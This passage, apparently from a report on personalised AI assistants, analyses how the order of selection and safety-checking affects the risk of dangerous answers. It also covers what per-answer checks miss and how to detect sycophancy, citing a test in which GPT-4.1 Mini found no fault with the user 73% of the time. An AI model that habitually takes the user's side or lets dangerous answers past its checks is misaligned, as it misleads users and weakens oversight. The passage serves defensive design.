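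The order of selection and checking affects the risk of giving a dangerous answer. Suppose a program generates 20 candidates, ten of them dangerous, and the user's reward favours the dangerous ones. Suppose also that the safety check misses 1% of dangerous answers and that its errors are independent. If the program checks every candidate first and then picks the user's favourite from those that pass, a dangerous answer gets through about 10% of the time, because the check could miss any of the ten. If the program picks the favourite first and refuses when it fails the check, the risk is 1%. Instead of refusing, the program could give an unpersonalised answer that has passed the same check.

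A check on the final text works with every method of personalisation, including prompting and rewriting, but the user has to wait for it before reading the answer. Each answer is checked separately, so the check can catch dangerous instructions but not missing options or a habit of taking the user's side.

To detect those problems, the system could generate a second answer without the profile and compare the two, which would take roughly twice the computation. It could also withhold the profile when a question calls for correction or disagreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. This is easier when the adaptation is separate from the served model than when it has been trained into the weights. But the model may be too agreeable even without the profile. In the test by Jain and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Mini found no fault with the user 73% of the time without any personal context.
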